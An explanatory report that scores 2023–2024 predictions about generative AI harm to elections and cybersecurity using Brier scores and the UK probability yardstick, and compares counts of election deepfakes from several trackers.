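# Forecasts of Generative AI Harm to Elections and Cybersecurity, 2023–2024, Scored Against What Happened

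## How can a warning be scored after the event?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code. It became a mass product between late 2022 and early 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, letting anyone with a browser generate a news story, a campaign speech or a working computer program in seconds. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had opened to the public a few months earlier, and they improved over 2023 until some of their output passed for photography. Start-ups began selling voice cloning, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording. By December 2024 tools for making convincing images were widely available, according to *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), and both fakes and allegations of fakery played a growing part in election campaigns.

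An unusually large number of countries, more than sixty, held national elections in 2024, including India, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union elected its parliament. During 2023 and early 2024, companies, governments and researchers predicted that generative AI, a new way of faking speech and pictures, would disrupt the voting. Security agencies and security firms made similar predictions about cyberattacks. Many of these predictions covered about two years, which have now passed, but they are hard to check, mostly because of how people worded them.

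Even a simple count of incidents depends on definitions. A deepfake usually means an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The EU AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also covers existing objects, places and events, provided the result would falsely appear authentic. An AI picture that falsely shows a real polling station on fire is therefore a deepfake under the Act, even if it shows no real person.

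A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019) for tricks such as slowing a video down, hiring a lookalike or passing off footage of one event as another. The standard example is a clip of the US politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed to make her seem drunk. *Cheap fake*, an entry in the Media Manipulation Casebook, cites reporting by the broadcaster NPR that deepfakes were mostly absent from the 2020 US presidential race because such tricks worked well enough. A tally of AI harm that includes cheap fakes will overstate what AI did.

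An influence operation is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to shape public opinion, often by a state, and it may use deepfakes, cheap fakes or neither. Phishing uses scam messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money, or into clicking a link that installs malicious software. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Security Awareness Month Recognise and Report Phishing* classes it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people rather than machines. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's computer or data, and its operators demand payment to undo the damage. They often steal the data as well, according to *Ransomware what you need to know* (2022) from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

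### Warnings and forecasts

A warning is a statement that something harmful could happen, while a forecast is a statement that something will happen by a given date, with some probability, in terms that another person can check. The distinction matters for scoring, although people use both words more loosely in practice. The Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* questions whether anyone has, or needs, an agreed definition of "warning".

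A warning can be useful without predicting a specific event. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, writes that warning traditionally meant telling decision-makers that aggression was becoming more likely, and complains that officials and the public now expect "specific event predictions" giving the who, where and when. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent drew on years of writing estimates for the CIA to defend the bare word "possible". He argued that an analyst sometimes knows only that a grave event is neither certain nor impossible. The analyst should then call it possible, give no odds, and hope that the reader makes contingency plans. No later event can contradict a warning of this kind.

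To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is the rule that decides whether the forecast came true. Metaculus is a website where people submit probabilities on questions about the future. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define every term, state the date in the text and leave as little as possible to argue about afterwards. They also borrow a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and answer the question with a definite yes or no. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does badly on this test because countries now fight without declaring war.

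"AI will threaten the election" is harder to score. Its only date is the one that "the election" implies, and a threat can exist without causing harm. A version that can be scored is "There is a 10% chance that, before polls close on 5 November 2024, a US county suspends voting because of a recording that the Associated Press reports to be AI-made." That wording is clumsy and narrow, but people who disagree about the risks of AI would still agree on whether the event happened.

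Professionals fall short of this standard too. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of one intelligence unit's reports. Roughly 16% of the unit's forecasts carried no number, even though its analysts routinely attached numbers to their judgements, because words such as "could" or "might" were too imprecise to convert. Among the numerical forecasts, about 20% described the event so loosely that expert coders could not say clearly whether it had occurred.

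### Four levels of claim

The largest ambiguity in the predictions about AI is how much harm the speaker meant. One sentence can make four quite different claims.

| Level of claim | What "AI will threaten the election" then means | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Somebody puts out AI-made material during the campaign | One confirmed example |
| Scale | AI-made material forms a large share of the misleading material in circulation | A count, a total to set it against, and a threshold |
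| Effect | AI-made material measurably changes what voters believe, or whether and how they vote | A comparison with similar voters who did not see it |
| Disruption | AI-made material changes the winner, or halts or delays the vote | A suspended poll, an annulled result, or an effect larger than the winning margin |

Suppose someone warns in the spring that "AI will threaten the election", and the audience pictures a stolen result. By the autumn, fact-checkers have logged 2,000 misleading items and confirmed that 40 of them are deepfakes. Surveys find no shift in opinion among people who saw the deepfakes, voting runs on time and the loser concedes. The warning came true if it meant only that AI would be used. If it meant use on a large scale, the deepfakes were 2% of the misleading items, which few people would call large. The surveys found no effect on opinion, though a small survey can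 miss a small change, and the predicted disruption did not happen. The person who gave the warning can still point to the 40 deepfakes and claim to have been right.

A harm can reach a higher level without meeting all the lower ones. One fake recording of a candidate, released the night before a close vote, might disrupt an election even if fakes were rare, so a low count alone does not refute a prediction of disruption. The same levels apply to cyberattacks. At the first, criminals use AI to write phishing messages; at the second, a large share of phishing is AI-written; at the third, more people fall for it or lose more money; and at the fourth, an attack forces a hospital to close.

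### Turning words into probabilities

Kent became interested in vocabulary after an embarrassing misunderstanding. In March 1951 the CIA's estimators judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

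British intelligence analysts handle this with a fixed table called the probability yardstick. The ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
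| Likely, or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The yardstick's gaps are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, developed the yardstick in the early 2000s and explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. "Realistic possibility" is the phrase most likely to mislead an outsider, because it sounds ominous but means slightly less likely than not.

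The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) uses the yardstick throughout, so a reader can convert its verbal judgements into numbers. The midpoint of each range is a reasonable choice: roughly 0.97 for "almost certain", 0.85 for "highly likely" and 0.30 for "unlikely". Most other predictions of the period have no such scale, so when a chief executive says that AI "could" swing an election, the scorer has to choose the probability.

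### The Brier score

Forecasts are easy to score once their probabilities and outcomes are known. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score for rain forecasts that forecasters could not improve by hedging or overstating their confidence. His rule, published in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), is still used in a slightly simplified form. The Brier score is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

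Suppose an agency calls one event almost certain (0.97), a second highly likely (0.85) and a third unlikely (0.30), and only the first two happen.

- Forecast 0.97, outcome yes: (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009
- Forecast 0.85, outcome yes: (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225
- Forecast 0.30, outcome no: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

The agency's average score is 0.038, which is good, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error penalizes confident misses heavily. If the "almost certain" event had not happened, that forecast would have scored 0.94 and the average would have risen to 0.35, worse than answering 50% to all three questions.

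Squaring the error also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters minimize the score they expect by reporting the probability they believe. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so scores in the 1950 paper run from 0 to 2 and are twice the ones used here.

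A good score on easy questions means little. In Brier's worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster with no skill who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.21 on today's scale, better than the 0.25 for always saying "50%". The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. Forecasters should therefore be compared with someone who knows only how often such events usually happen. Predicting in 2023 that criminals would still be sending phishing emails in 2025 took no skill. Mandel and Barnes found an average of 0.074 for their intelligence unit, which gives some idea of what capable professionals achieve on questions of mixed difficulty.

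They also measured calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events an analyst calls 70% likely should happen. Their analysts were, if anything, underconfident. But calibration can be measured only over many forecasts. It takes roughly a hundred questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, and no institution made close to that many checkable predictions about generative AI. For a handful of forecasts, a Brier score can identify the worst mistakes but reveals little about the forecaster's skill.

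### The world that nobody observed

Some predictions are hard to score even when they give an event, a date and a probability. Strictly, "AI will increase cyberattacks" means that there will be more attacks than there would have been without AI, which is different from the number rising over time. Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI.

The total number of attacks doesn't show how much AI contributed. Suppose attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,300 in two years. AI may have added the 300, but criminals may instead have found a flaw in popular software, or a new law may have required companies to report attacks they used to hide. AI can also increase attacks while the total falls. Attacks might fall from 1,000 to 900 because the police broke up two large gangs, when they would have fallen to 700 if the remaining gangs had not had AI. The NCSC wrote that a rise in the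 volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI, but such a rise could have many other explanations.

Elections have the same problem. If a campaign worker who would once have slowed down a video to mislead voters now clones a voice instead, the number of deepfakes rises by one, but the amount of deception may not change.

Researchers can close part of the gap by running experiments. They can send AI-written and human-written phishing messages to randomly chosen groups and compare how many people click, or show a deepfake to half of a sample of voters. These experiments measure the effect AI can have on the people in the study. Extending the results to a national crime figure or an election result requires assumptions, and it is fair to ask for them in writing.

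Scoring a warning also requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. If a warning leads telephone companies to block AI-voiced calls and no flood of calls arrives, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) repeats a paradox from the intelligence literature, that successful warnings tend to look like false alarms because they give people time to act. Ikani would rather place warnings on a spectrum than pass or fail them, and asks three things of each: whether the analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the message reached the people who could act, and whether those people took it seriously. That seems right for judging a warning system. But anyone whose predicted disaster failed to arrive can say that the warning prevented it, so defending a particular prediction this way needs separate evidence, such as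 records of attempts that somebody caught and stopped.

### Verdicts

A prediction is *borne out* if the event it described happened by the predicted date and at the level it claimed. It is *partly borne out* if a substantial part of the event happened, or if the event happened at a lower level than claimed, as when a forecast predicts a wave of deepfakes and only a few appear. It is *not borne out* if the date passed and the prediction was neither borne out nor partly borne out. A prediction *cannot be scored* if it describes no event, commits its author to nothing, or could be settled only with evidence that nobody has.

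Vague warnings need a somewhat charitable reading. If a warning has no date, a scorer can use the time horizon of the document it appears in, as Mandel and Barnes did. If the level of harm is unclear, the author's examples usually show it. An author who mentions rigged results, for instance, is predicting more than a few odd pictures on social media.

These verdicts suit predictions that come down on one side. The Brier score, where lower is better, is fairer to a stated probability near the middle. If the harm does not happen, an analyst who called it a "realistic possibility", at 0.45, scores about 0.20, which is not a serious miss. An analyst who called it almost certain, at about 0.97, scores 0.94.

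A warning scored "not borne out" is also labelled *early* if the event happened after the predicted date. It still counts as a miss, because people who spent money to be ready for 2024 relied on the date as much as on the event. The label records that a forecaster with the right mechanism and the wrong year made a smaller mistake than one whose mechanism never operated. It applies only once the event has happened, since otherwise any failed prediction could be called early indefinitely.

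## What was predicted about the 2024 elections?

None of the best-known predictions about AI and the 2024 elections was precise enough to pass the clairvoyant test. Most were tied to an election date, but hardly any included a probability. The predicted harms ranged from someone using a chatbot to the collapse of states. The original wording matters because some predictions lost their hedges when other people repeated them.

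### What technology executives said

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley had been reading a paper in which large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicted how groups of people would answer opinion surveys. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to write messages that change how people vote. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern. He worried about "interactive disinformation" that works on voters one at a time, noted that the country faced "an election next year" while the models kept improving, and said he was "nervous about it".

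Altman's answer contains no testable prediction. The closest he came was fairly reassuring. He said Photoshop fooled people for a while, until they learned that pictures might be doctored, and he expected the same to happen again "on steroids", with help from regulation, company policy and public education.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, testified alongside him and made firmer predictions. Marcus said that AI systems would produce "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before" and that outsiders "will use them to affect our elections". He gave no date, and "use them to affect" could mean that outsiders would try or that they would succeed. Marcus also described what researchers call the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. He argued that as chatbots invent more false evidence,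 "anybody can deny anything".

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told CNBC in June 2023 that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess". He blamed social media companies for failing to solve the problem of AI fakes and for shrinking the teams that police content, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'*. At a festival in Aspen on 26 June, he said the campaign would be "full, full of false information that anyone can generate" and that every politician would use generative AI to harm opponents, as Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023) reported. In October, the Harvard Gazette (2023) reported that he expected the elections in India, the United States and Europe to be awash with fake AI material.

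Schmidt's prediction gave a date and a list of places, and he did not hedge it. The fair reading of "every politician" is that campaigns on all sides would use AI routinely, since the literal claim would fail if a single candidate abstained. "Mess" is vaguer, but his reason for it, that platforms would fail to stop the fakes, suggests that he expected large numbers of them. Predicting only that fakes would be used would have told people little by then. Republicans had already used fake images that month, as Ron Klain, President Biden's former chief of staff, pointed out at the same festival.

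The Soufan Center, a security think tank, made a similar case four days later in *The Potential Threat Artificial Intelligence Poses to the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2023), writing that unregulated AI threatened "further chaos" and a loss of public trust. It cited DeepMedia, a deepfake-detection company, which had counted three times as many deepfake videos and eight times as many voice deepfakes online as in 2022. Those increases are steep, but they do not establish the scale of the problem.

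In January 2024 OpenAI published its approach to the year's elections. It barred people from building campaigning and lobbying applications with its tools and admitted that it was still working out how good those tools were at personalised persuasion. Altman had worried about such persuasion the previous May, and OpenAI could not yet say whether his worry was justified. On 16 February, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. They agreed that such content could endanger the integrity of elections and promised to work on labelling, detecting and responding to it through 2024. Their definition covered convincing fake audio, video and images but not text, so it excluded the kind of persuasive chatbot that worried Altman.

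Promises cannot be scored as forecasts, though they bear on any later claim that precautions prevented the harm.

### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024*, published on 10 January 2024, ranked "misinformation and disinformation" first among 34 global risks over the next two years. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts from business, government, universities and civil society, conducted between 4 September and 9 October 2023.

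The Forum asked respondents to rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7 and averaged the answers. Misinformation ranked first with an average of 4.7. About 54% of respondents gave it a 5 or more, and about a quarter gave it a 3 or less. War between states ranked fifth with 4.2.

The average severity score of 4.7, on a scale of 1 to 7, can't be evaluated with a Brier score, which requires a probability. One respondent may give a 6 because some moderate harm seems nearly certain, and another because a disaster seems to have one chance in ten. The average doesn't distinguish between them. Dividing 4.7 by 7 gives 0.67, while rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1 gives 0.62, and there is no reason to prefer either. The risk's rank also doesn't give a probability, since a risk can rank first in a year when all the risks are small.

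Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey rated false information in general, not AI-generated falsehoods or their effect on elections. The Forum defined the risk as persistent false information that spreads widely and shifts public opinion "in a significant way" towards distrust of facts and authority. That definition includes cheap fakes and ordinary lying, and it assumes that the false information works. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a separate entry, which ranked 29th of 34 over two years in the 2024 edition, according to the Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing*. Even the sceptical *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) blurs this distinction, saying that the Forum's 2024 and 2025 reports listed adverse outcomes of AI, together with misinformation, as potentially severe within two years.

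Another question in the survey came closer to measuring likelihood. The Forum asked respondents to pick up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53% picked AI-generated misinformation, second to extreme weather at 66%. The 53% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If every respondent had put the chance at 20% and thought no more than four other risks were more likely, all of them would have picked it.

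The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies which risks most threatened their own country over the next two years. Misinformation ranked first in India but lower in six other places that held elections in 2024: sixth in the United States, eighth in the European Union, 11th in Britain and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa.

The Forum's report went well beyond the survey. It warned that misinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" within two years, that is, by January 2026. It listed Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries about to vote. The possible consequences included violent protests and terrorism and, in extreme cases, internal conflict and state collapse, so the claim can only be classed as a forecast of disruption. The report gave no probability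 beyond "may", and the Forum's own web summary dropped even that, saying that misinformation "will present one of the biggest ever challenges" to the democratic process.

One of the report's firmer predictions was that overlapping campaigns "will likely" overwhelm the capacity of social media companies to protect their platforms. This prediction deserves more attention than it has had, because it specifies a mechanism and could in principle be checked once "overwhelm" is defined.

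### Surveys of concern

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The survey asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. Journalists and researchers often cite the 86% figure as the view of AI experts.

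The question covered the next thirty years, so the 2024 elections were at most a small part of what respondents had in mind. The survey team say they cannot tell whether respondents found a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous. Only 15% of those contacted took part, and the team describe them as experts in AI who are not known to be skilled at forecasting. The team did collect probabilities for other questions, such as a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, but they never asked for the probability that AI would damage an election.

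The public was just as worried. In a UK survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 87.4% of respondents were concerned about deepfakes affecting election results, and 54.7% were very concerned. Simon and Altay cite an eight-country survey in which 84% were concerned about people using AI to create fake content. These numbers may help explain why politicians and companies acted, but they measure concern and can't be scored as forecasts.

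### What governments predicted

Officials were calmer than executives, and some used terms that correspond to numerical probabilities. Looking ahead to the next UK general election, the NCSC predicted in its *Annual Review 2023* (2023), published on 14 November 2023, that large language models "will almost certainly be used to generate fabricated content", that hyper-realistic bots would make disinformation easier to spread, and that the media manipulation behind deepfake campaigns would "likely become more advanced". The NCSC (2023) press release of the same day gave January 2025 as the deadline for the vote.

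On the UK yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 0.97 and "likely" about 0.65. The prediction about bots includes no such term, and checking it would require knowing what would have happened in Britain without AI. The most confident prediction was also the easiest, because ChatGPT was already a year old and it would have been very surprising if nobody in Britain had used a chatbot to fabricate something before the vote. The NCSC thought that AI posed a bigger threat by enabling existing techniques than by creating entirely new risks. A UK government paper on generative AI risks to 2025 had made much the same argument the month before. The NCSC also noted that British voters mark paper ballots in pencil, which makes it hard to tamper with the count.

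In a fact sheet dated 18 January 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises local election officials, judged that generative AI "will likely not introduce new risks" to election infrastructure in the 2024 election cycle but "may amplify existing risks" (CISA, 2024). It said attackers could use AI to clone an election worker's voice to get into an office's systems, generate fake voter calls to overwhelm a call centre, forge election records, or spread false polling times by chatbot. CISA did not say that any of these would happen, but its statement about new risks is a prediction. It would be wrong if someone mounted a kind of attack that election officials had never had to plan for.

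The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, took the same line that spring. The headline of Government Executive's *AI is creating ‘more sophisticated’ but not unprecedented election threats* (2024) comes from a department official. *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024) describes an internal assessment that ABC News obtained in May. The department's analysts judged that generative AI tools "likely provide" foreign and domestic actors with "enhanced opportunities for interference". This claim falls below the lowest of the four levels. It would be true even if nobody used those opportunities, so the election could not have contradicted it.

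The most careful official statements came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies and published updates in the months before the vote. In July 2024, an official called AI "a malign influence accelerant" (The Washington Times, 2024). At a press briefing on 23 September, another official, speaking anonymously, repeated the phrase and added that AI was "not yet a revolutionary influence tool" (Connecticut Public, 2024). ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) stated that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations, but that the agencies had not "thus far" seen it revolutionise them.

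Both versions describe the present, and "not yet" does not predict what would happen in November. But the September update contains a conditional prediction. ODNI wrote that the risk depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without being caught, build sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread what they made. Few other warnings of the period included the conditions an attacker would have to meet.

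On 21 October, fifteen days before the presidential election, ODNI made more direct predictions in *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024). It expected foreign influence efforts to intensify before election day, with some of the social media posts "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced". This was a fairly safe prediction, since the September update had already reported Russia and Iran using generative AI. ODNI also judged that foreign actors "almost certainly" could not manipulate election processes on a scale that would change the presidential result without detection. US intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" to mean a probability of 95% to 99%. The judgement covers interference with voting and counting, whatever tools an attacker uses, but not attempts to persuade voters. Even so, it is the only official prediction here that gave a probability for a specified level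 of disruption, which ODNI expected not to happen.

### Researchers who expected less

The Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute that works on voting, published a series on AI and democracy in 2023. Its essay *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* describes risks similar to those experts had warned about for two decades and recommends familiar remedies such as paper records of votes and routine audits. The essay urges much more work before 2024 but expects the bigger, faster and stealthier cyberattacks further in the future.

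A May 2024 report by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. The researchers found no clear evidence that results in those elections had differed significantly from the polls. They concluded that the effect on specific results was limited so far, and worried more about distrust of online sources, harassment of politicians, and candidates who might exploit the confusion. TechInformed summarised the report before the UK general election of 4 July.

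Comparing the result with polls is a limited test because it can detect only late changes in opinion. If a fake changes people's minds a month before the vote, later polls will reflect that change too, and the result can still match them. The institute's position on the British election amounts to little direct effect on the result and some damage to trust, and it gives no probability for either.

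Two groups of academics publicly dissented while the alarm was still growing. In June 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. They agreed with Schmidt that a great deal of AI material was coming but disagreed about its effects. They expected AI to make disinformation cheaper to produce without giving its makers new abilities, because the hard part is getting people to see it. They took other harms, such as fake nude images, more seriously.

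In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears of AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were all overblown. Simon and Altay have since cited the article as evidence that they doubted AI's effect on elections before the results were in, contrasting it with language from the time such as "tech-enabled Armageddon".

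The dissenters were no more precise than the people they criticised. Neither paper gives a deadline or a probability, and "overblown" means only that someone else's unstated number is too high. To score them like the other forecasters, we have to restate their claim as a prediction that AI-made material may be plentiful but will not measurably change how people vote in national elections. Good evidence that a fake changed a significant number of votes in 2024 would count against them.

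### The register

The table puts the predictions in order of date. Where a speaker gave no probability, it records the verb or adverb instead.

| Date | Who | Claim | Horizon | Probability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman | "Nervous" about AI persuading voters one by one | 2024 US election | None | Concern only |
| May 2023 | Gary Marcus | Outsiders will use AI to affect US elections | None | "Will" | Use or effect |
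| June 2023 | Kapoor and Narayanan | Cheaper disinformation, no new powers | None | None | Scale, little effect |
| June–Oct 2023 | Eric Schmidt | Elections a "mess", awash with AI fakes | 2024 | "Going to be" | Scale |
| Oct 2023 | Simon, Altay and Mercier | Fears of AI misinformation are overblown | None | None | Little effect |
| 2023 | Brennan Center | Familiar security risks, worse attacks later | 2024 and beyond | None | Use |
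| Nov 2023 | NCSC | Language models used to fabricate content | UK vote due by Jan 2025 | Almost certain, about 0.97 | Use |
| Nov 2023 | NCSC | Deepfake campaigns become more advanced | UK vote due by Jan 2025 | Likely, about 0.65 | Use |
| Jan 2024 | World Economic Forum | Misinformation radically disrupts several elections | Jan 2026 | "May" | Disruption |
| Jan 2024 | Grace and colleagues | 86% of AI researchers see substantial or extreme concern | Thirty years | None | Concern only |
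| Jan 2024 | CISA | No new risks to election infrastructure | 2024 US cycle | "Likely" | Use |
| May 2024 | US Homeland Security | More opportunities for interference | 2024 US cycle | "Likely" | Below use |
| May 2024 | Alan Turing Institute | Little effect on results, some damage to trust | UK vote, July 2024 | None | Effect |
| Sept 2024 | ODNI | AI speeds up influence operations, no revolution so far | Present | None | Use |
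| Oct 2024 | ODNI | Influence efforts intensify, some posts AI-made | 5 Nov 2024 | "Likely" for AI-made posts | Use |
| Oct 2024 | ODNI | No undetected tampering that changes the result | Presidential election | Almost certain, about 0.97 | No disruption |

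## How much AI-generated material appeared in the 2024 elections?

Several groups counted AI-made material during the 2024 elections, and their totals run from 27 to about 275,000. Both totals are reasonable, but they count different things. The first covers fakes that went viral around three elections in Europe, and the second covers pictures that one research team's software classified as AI-made in three months of posts about the US presidential race. Either total is enough to show that people used AI, the lowest of the four levels of claim. Whether they used it on a large scale depends on how much other material was circulating, which few of the groups measured.

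### Cases that reached the news

Staff at most trackers searched news coverage for reports of AI in campaigns and logged each one. WIRED, a technology magazine, kept a list of known cases in elections worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the 2023 dissenters, reviewed all 78 cases on it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

Of the 78 cases, 39 were classed as deceptive, meaning that somebody appeared to have used AI to make people believe something false, for example that a candidate had said something they hadn't. The other 39 included satire, chatbots' wrong answers to honest questions, and candidates' open use of AI to translate speeches. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better campaign material, not to mislead anyone. One candidate in California who had lost his voice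 to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to speak to voters, and told them so.

The even split between deceptive and non-deceptive cases is slightly less certain than it looks. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used a politician's face, and without them the non-deceptive share rises to 39 of 74, or 53%. Parody is a bigger problem for the count. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes AI clips that their makers may have labelled as jokes but that other people, including Elon Musk, reposted without the label. Anyone who classifies clips by the maker's intent will count these as non-deceptive, though some people who saw the reposts may have believed them.

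Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of making similar content without AI for the 39 deceptive cases, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. WIRED had mistakenly listed one video as AI when it actually showed a hired actor.

That estimate is good evidence that any party or government could have made these fakes years earlier. It is weaker evidence about people with no money, and weaker still about how many fakes could have been made. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the magician who cloned Joe Biden's voice for a New Hampshire robocall said the job took 20 minutes and $1. Paying a few hundred dollars instead of one makes no difference to a foreign intelligence service that wants a single recording, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants a thousand versions for a thousand kinds of voter.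 Sam Altman had worried about something close to this, though the thousand versions would still need an audience. The estimate gives the price of one fake at a time, so it can't test that worry.

The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US think tank, kept a longer list. GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. The list starts in September 2023, so it includes the fake audio of a party leader that spread just before Slovakia's election. Audio appeared in 69% of entries, video in 55%, and still images in 20% (many entries combined them). GMF excluded text and required each item to have coverage from the international press or fact-checkers. Items reported only by a local outlet needed a second source. GMF counted clips that told the same story at about the same time as one entry, so the 133 entries could represent many more files.

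Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff at Purdue University introduced their database of political deepfakes in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). Tuquero reports that satire was its largest category, followed by attempts to damage somebody's reputation and then entertainment. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) found a similar mixture when they merged two trackers in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*. They sorted the material into seven categories, only some of them sinister: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing.

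The largest worldwide list of incidents came from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and lists 215 incidents. Nine in ten involved making content, such as audio messages, images, videos or posts. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents, foreign actors 20%, and other known sources 9%. The source of the remaining 46% is unknown, so the true foreign share could be anywhere from 20% to 66%.

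IPIE also catalogued 69% of the incidents, or about 148, as harmful. This figure can't be compared directly with Kapoor and Narayanan's half because the two labels mean different things. According to its press release, IPIE (2025), the researchers worked from global media reports, and 69% of the incidents "were portrayed as having a harmful role". Reporters tend to write about AI in politics when something has gone wrong, so a party that drafts its leaflets with a chatbot seldom appears in the news or the database.

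The Alan Turing Institute used a stricter standard, counting only confirmed cases that had gone viral. It found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The institute's researchers followed public reporting closely, Sam Stockwell, one of its staff, told a parliamentary committee (Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). For the United States, Gilbert + Tobin quotes the institute as finding "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation than in elections earlier in the year.

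### How 78 cases can reach 80% of countries

Some trackers also measured how widely AI had spread. Their figures differ by a factor of nearly five, mostly because they counted different things. The Turing Institute's figure here is from May 2024, as TechInformed reported it.

| Who counted | Period | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute | January 2023 to May 2024 | AI interference in a national election | 19 of 112 elections (17%) |
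| GMF | From autumn 2023 | A significant deepfake campaign | 39% of elections |
| IPIE | 2024 | Any reported political use of generative AI | 80% of 50 countries |

IPIE's finding that AI fakes appeared in 80% of countries is compatible with WIRED's count of only 78 cases worldwide. If 78 cases fell at random across 50 countries, the chance that a given country had none would be (49/50)⁷⁸, or about 0.21. Roughly 40 of the 50 countries (79%) would then have at least one case, and a typical country would have one or two. If fact-checkers in each country also logged 200 false stories, or 10,000 in all, the 78 cases would make up only 0.8% of them.

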